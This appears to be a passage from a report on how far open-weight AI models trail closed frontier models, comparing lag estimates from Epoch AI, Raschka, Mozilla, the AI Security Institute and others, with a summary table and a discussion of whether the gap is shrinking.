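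A simple calculation makes this concrete. Suppose a leader spends ten times as much as a follower, and both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. At the rates above, a dollar of training goes about 3.9 times further each year (2.8 from algorithms times 1.4 from hardware). If budgets stay fixed, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

log(10) / log(3.9) ≈ 1.7 years.

By then the leader's effective compute has also grown and is still ten times as large. If both also triple their budgets every year, the multiplier is 11.7 and the delay falls to about 11 months, although the leader's tenfold advantage remains. A shorter lag in months may therefore mean only that the field is moving faster.

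The argument depends on the leader sharing its methods, willingly or not. If the leader can keep an important method secret, its lead grows. The lead also matters less for tasks where performance has a natural limit. For example, a better model adds little to spam once a cheap model can write it as convincingly as any person.

For misuse, the access effect is the important one, because a model can do the same harm to a victim whether or not a better model exists. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The same page reports that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models from a year or less earlier. Pilz and colleagues conclude that leading developers should look for dangerous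 capabilities early and governments should use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare defences.

### Measuring how far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured the lag between closed and open-weight models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

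The test for "significantly better" is lenient. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Under the lenient rule, a model with few test results can look closer to the frontier because its score is uncertain.

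In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses a simpler method and a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from when a public closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. His figures at release tend to be lower than an average over every day, because each model is most up to date when it is released. They also don't account for uncertainty in the scores.

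Some estimates use particular skills instead of a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and their limit doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag was

log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for the next version of GLM on Epoch AI's hacking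 index.

| Source | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
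| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |

None of these numbers is directly comparable with GPT-3's 33 months, which counts forward from the release of a particular closed model until an open one matched it. Epoch AI and Raschka count backwards from an open model. The two methods give very different results for Llama 3.1 405B. It was released 16 months after GPT-4, but Raschka puts it only 71 days behind, which is the time since GPT-4o's release. Closed models had improved little in the year after GPT-4, so an open model that passed GPT-4 was almost level with the newest closed ones.

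The choice of tests matters as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind. Cloutier and colleagues consider the model a match for GPT-4o, which was seven months older. On Epoch AI's scores, the first closed model to rank above DeepSeek-V3 appears to be OpenAI's o1-preview, released three and a half months before it.

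Most of these measures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their chosen tests but still preferred Fable for their own work. The indexes also cover only models that outsiders can test, and leading laboratories may have better ones in private. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it may be closer to what users notice.

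A lag in months also does not measure how far apart the models are in capability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models had made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match them.

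### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend in one index to a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. He also noted that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Cloutier and colleagues make a more careful case that open models are catching up faster. They argue that no single set of benchmarks works for all years, because developers eventually master each one, so they use different tests for each of three eras. In each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. This took about 17 months for early chatbots, 8.5 months for the first reasoning models, and 4.8 or 6 months for models that work as agents, depending on which closed model is counted as the first. They describe the time as halving from each era to the next.

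Three eras are few data points, and the authors chose where each began. They also report that leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4 releases for the first era, 2.2 for the second and 2.9 or 3.6 for the third. Open models now match a given closed model much sooner than they did in GPT-3's day, but the number of newer closed models released in the meantime is about the same or slightly higher.
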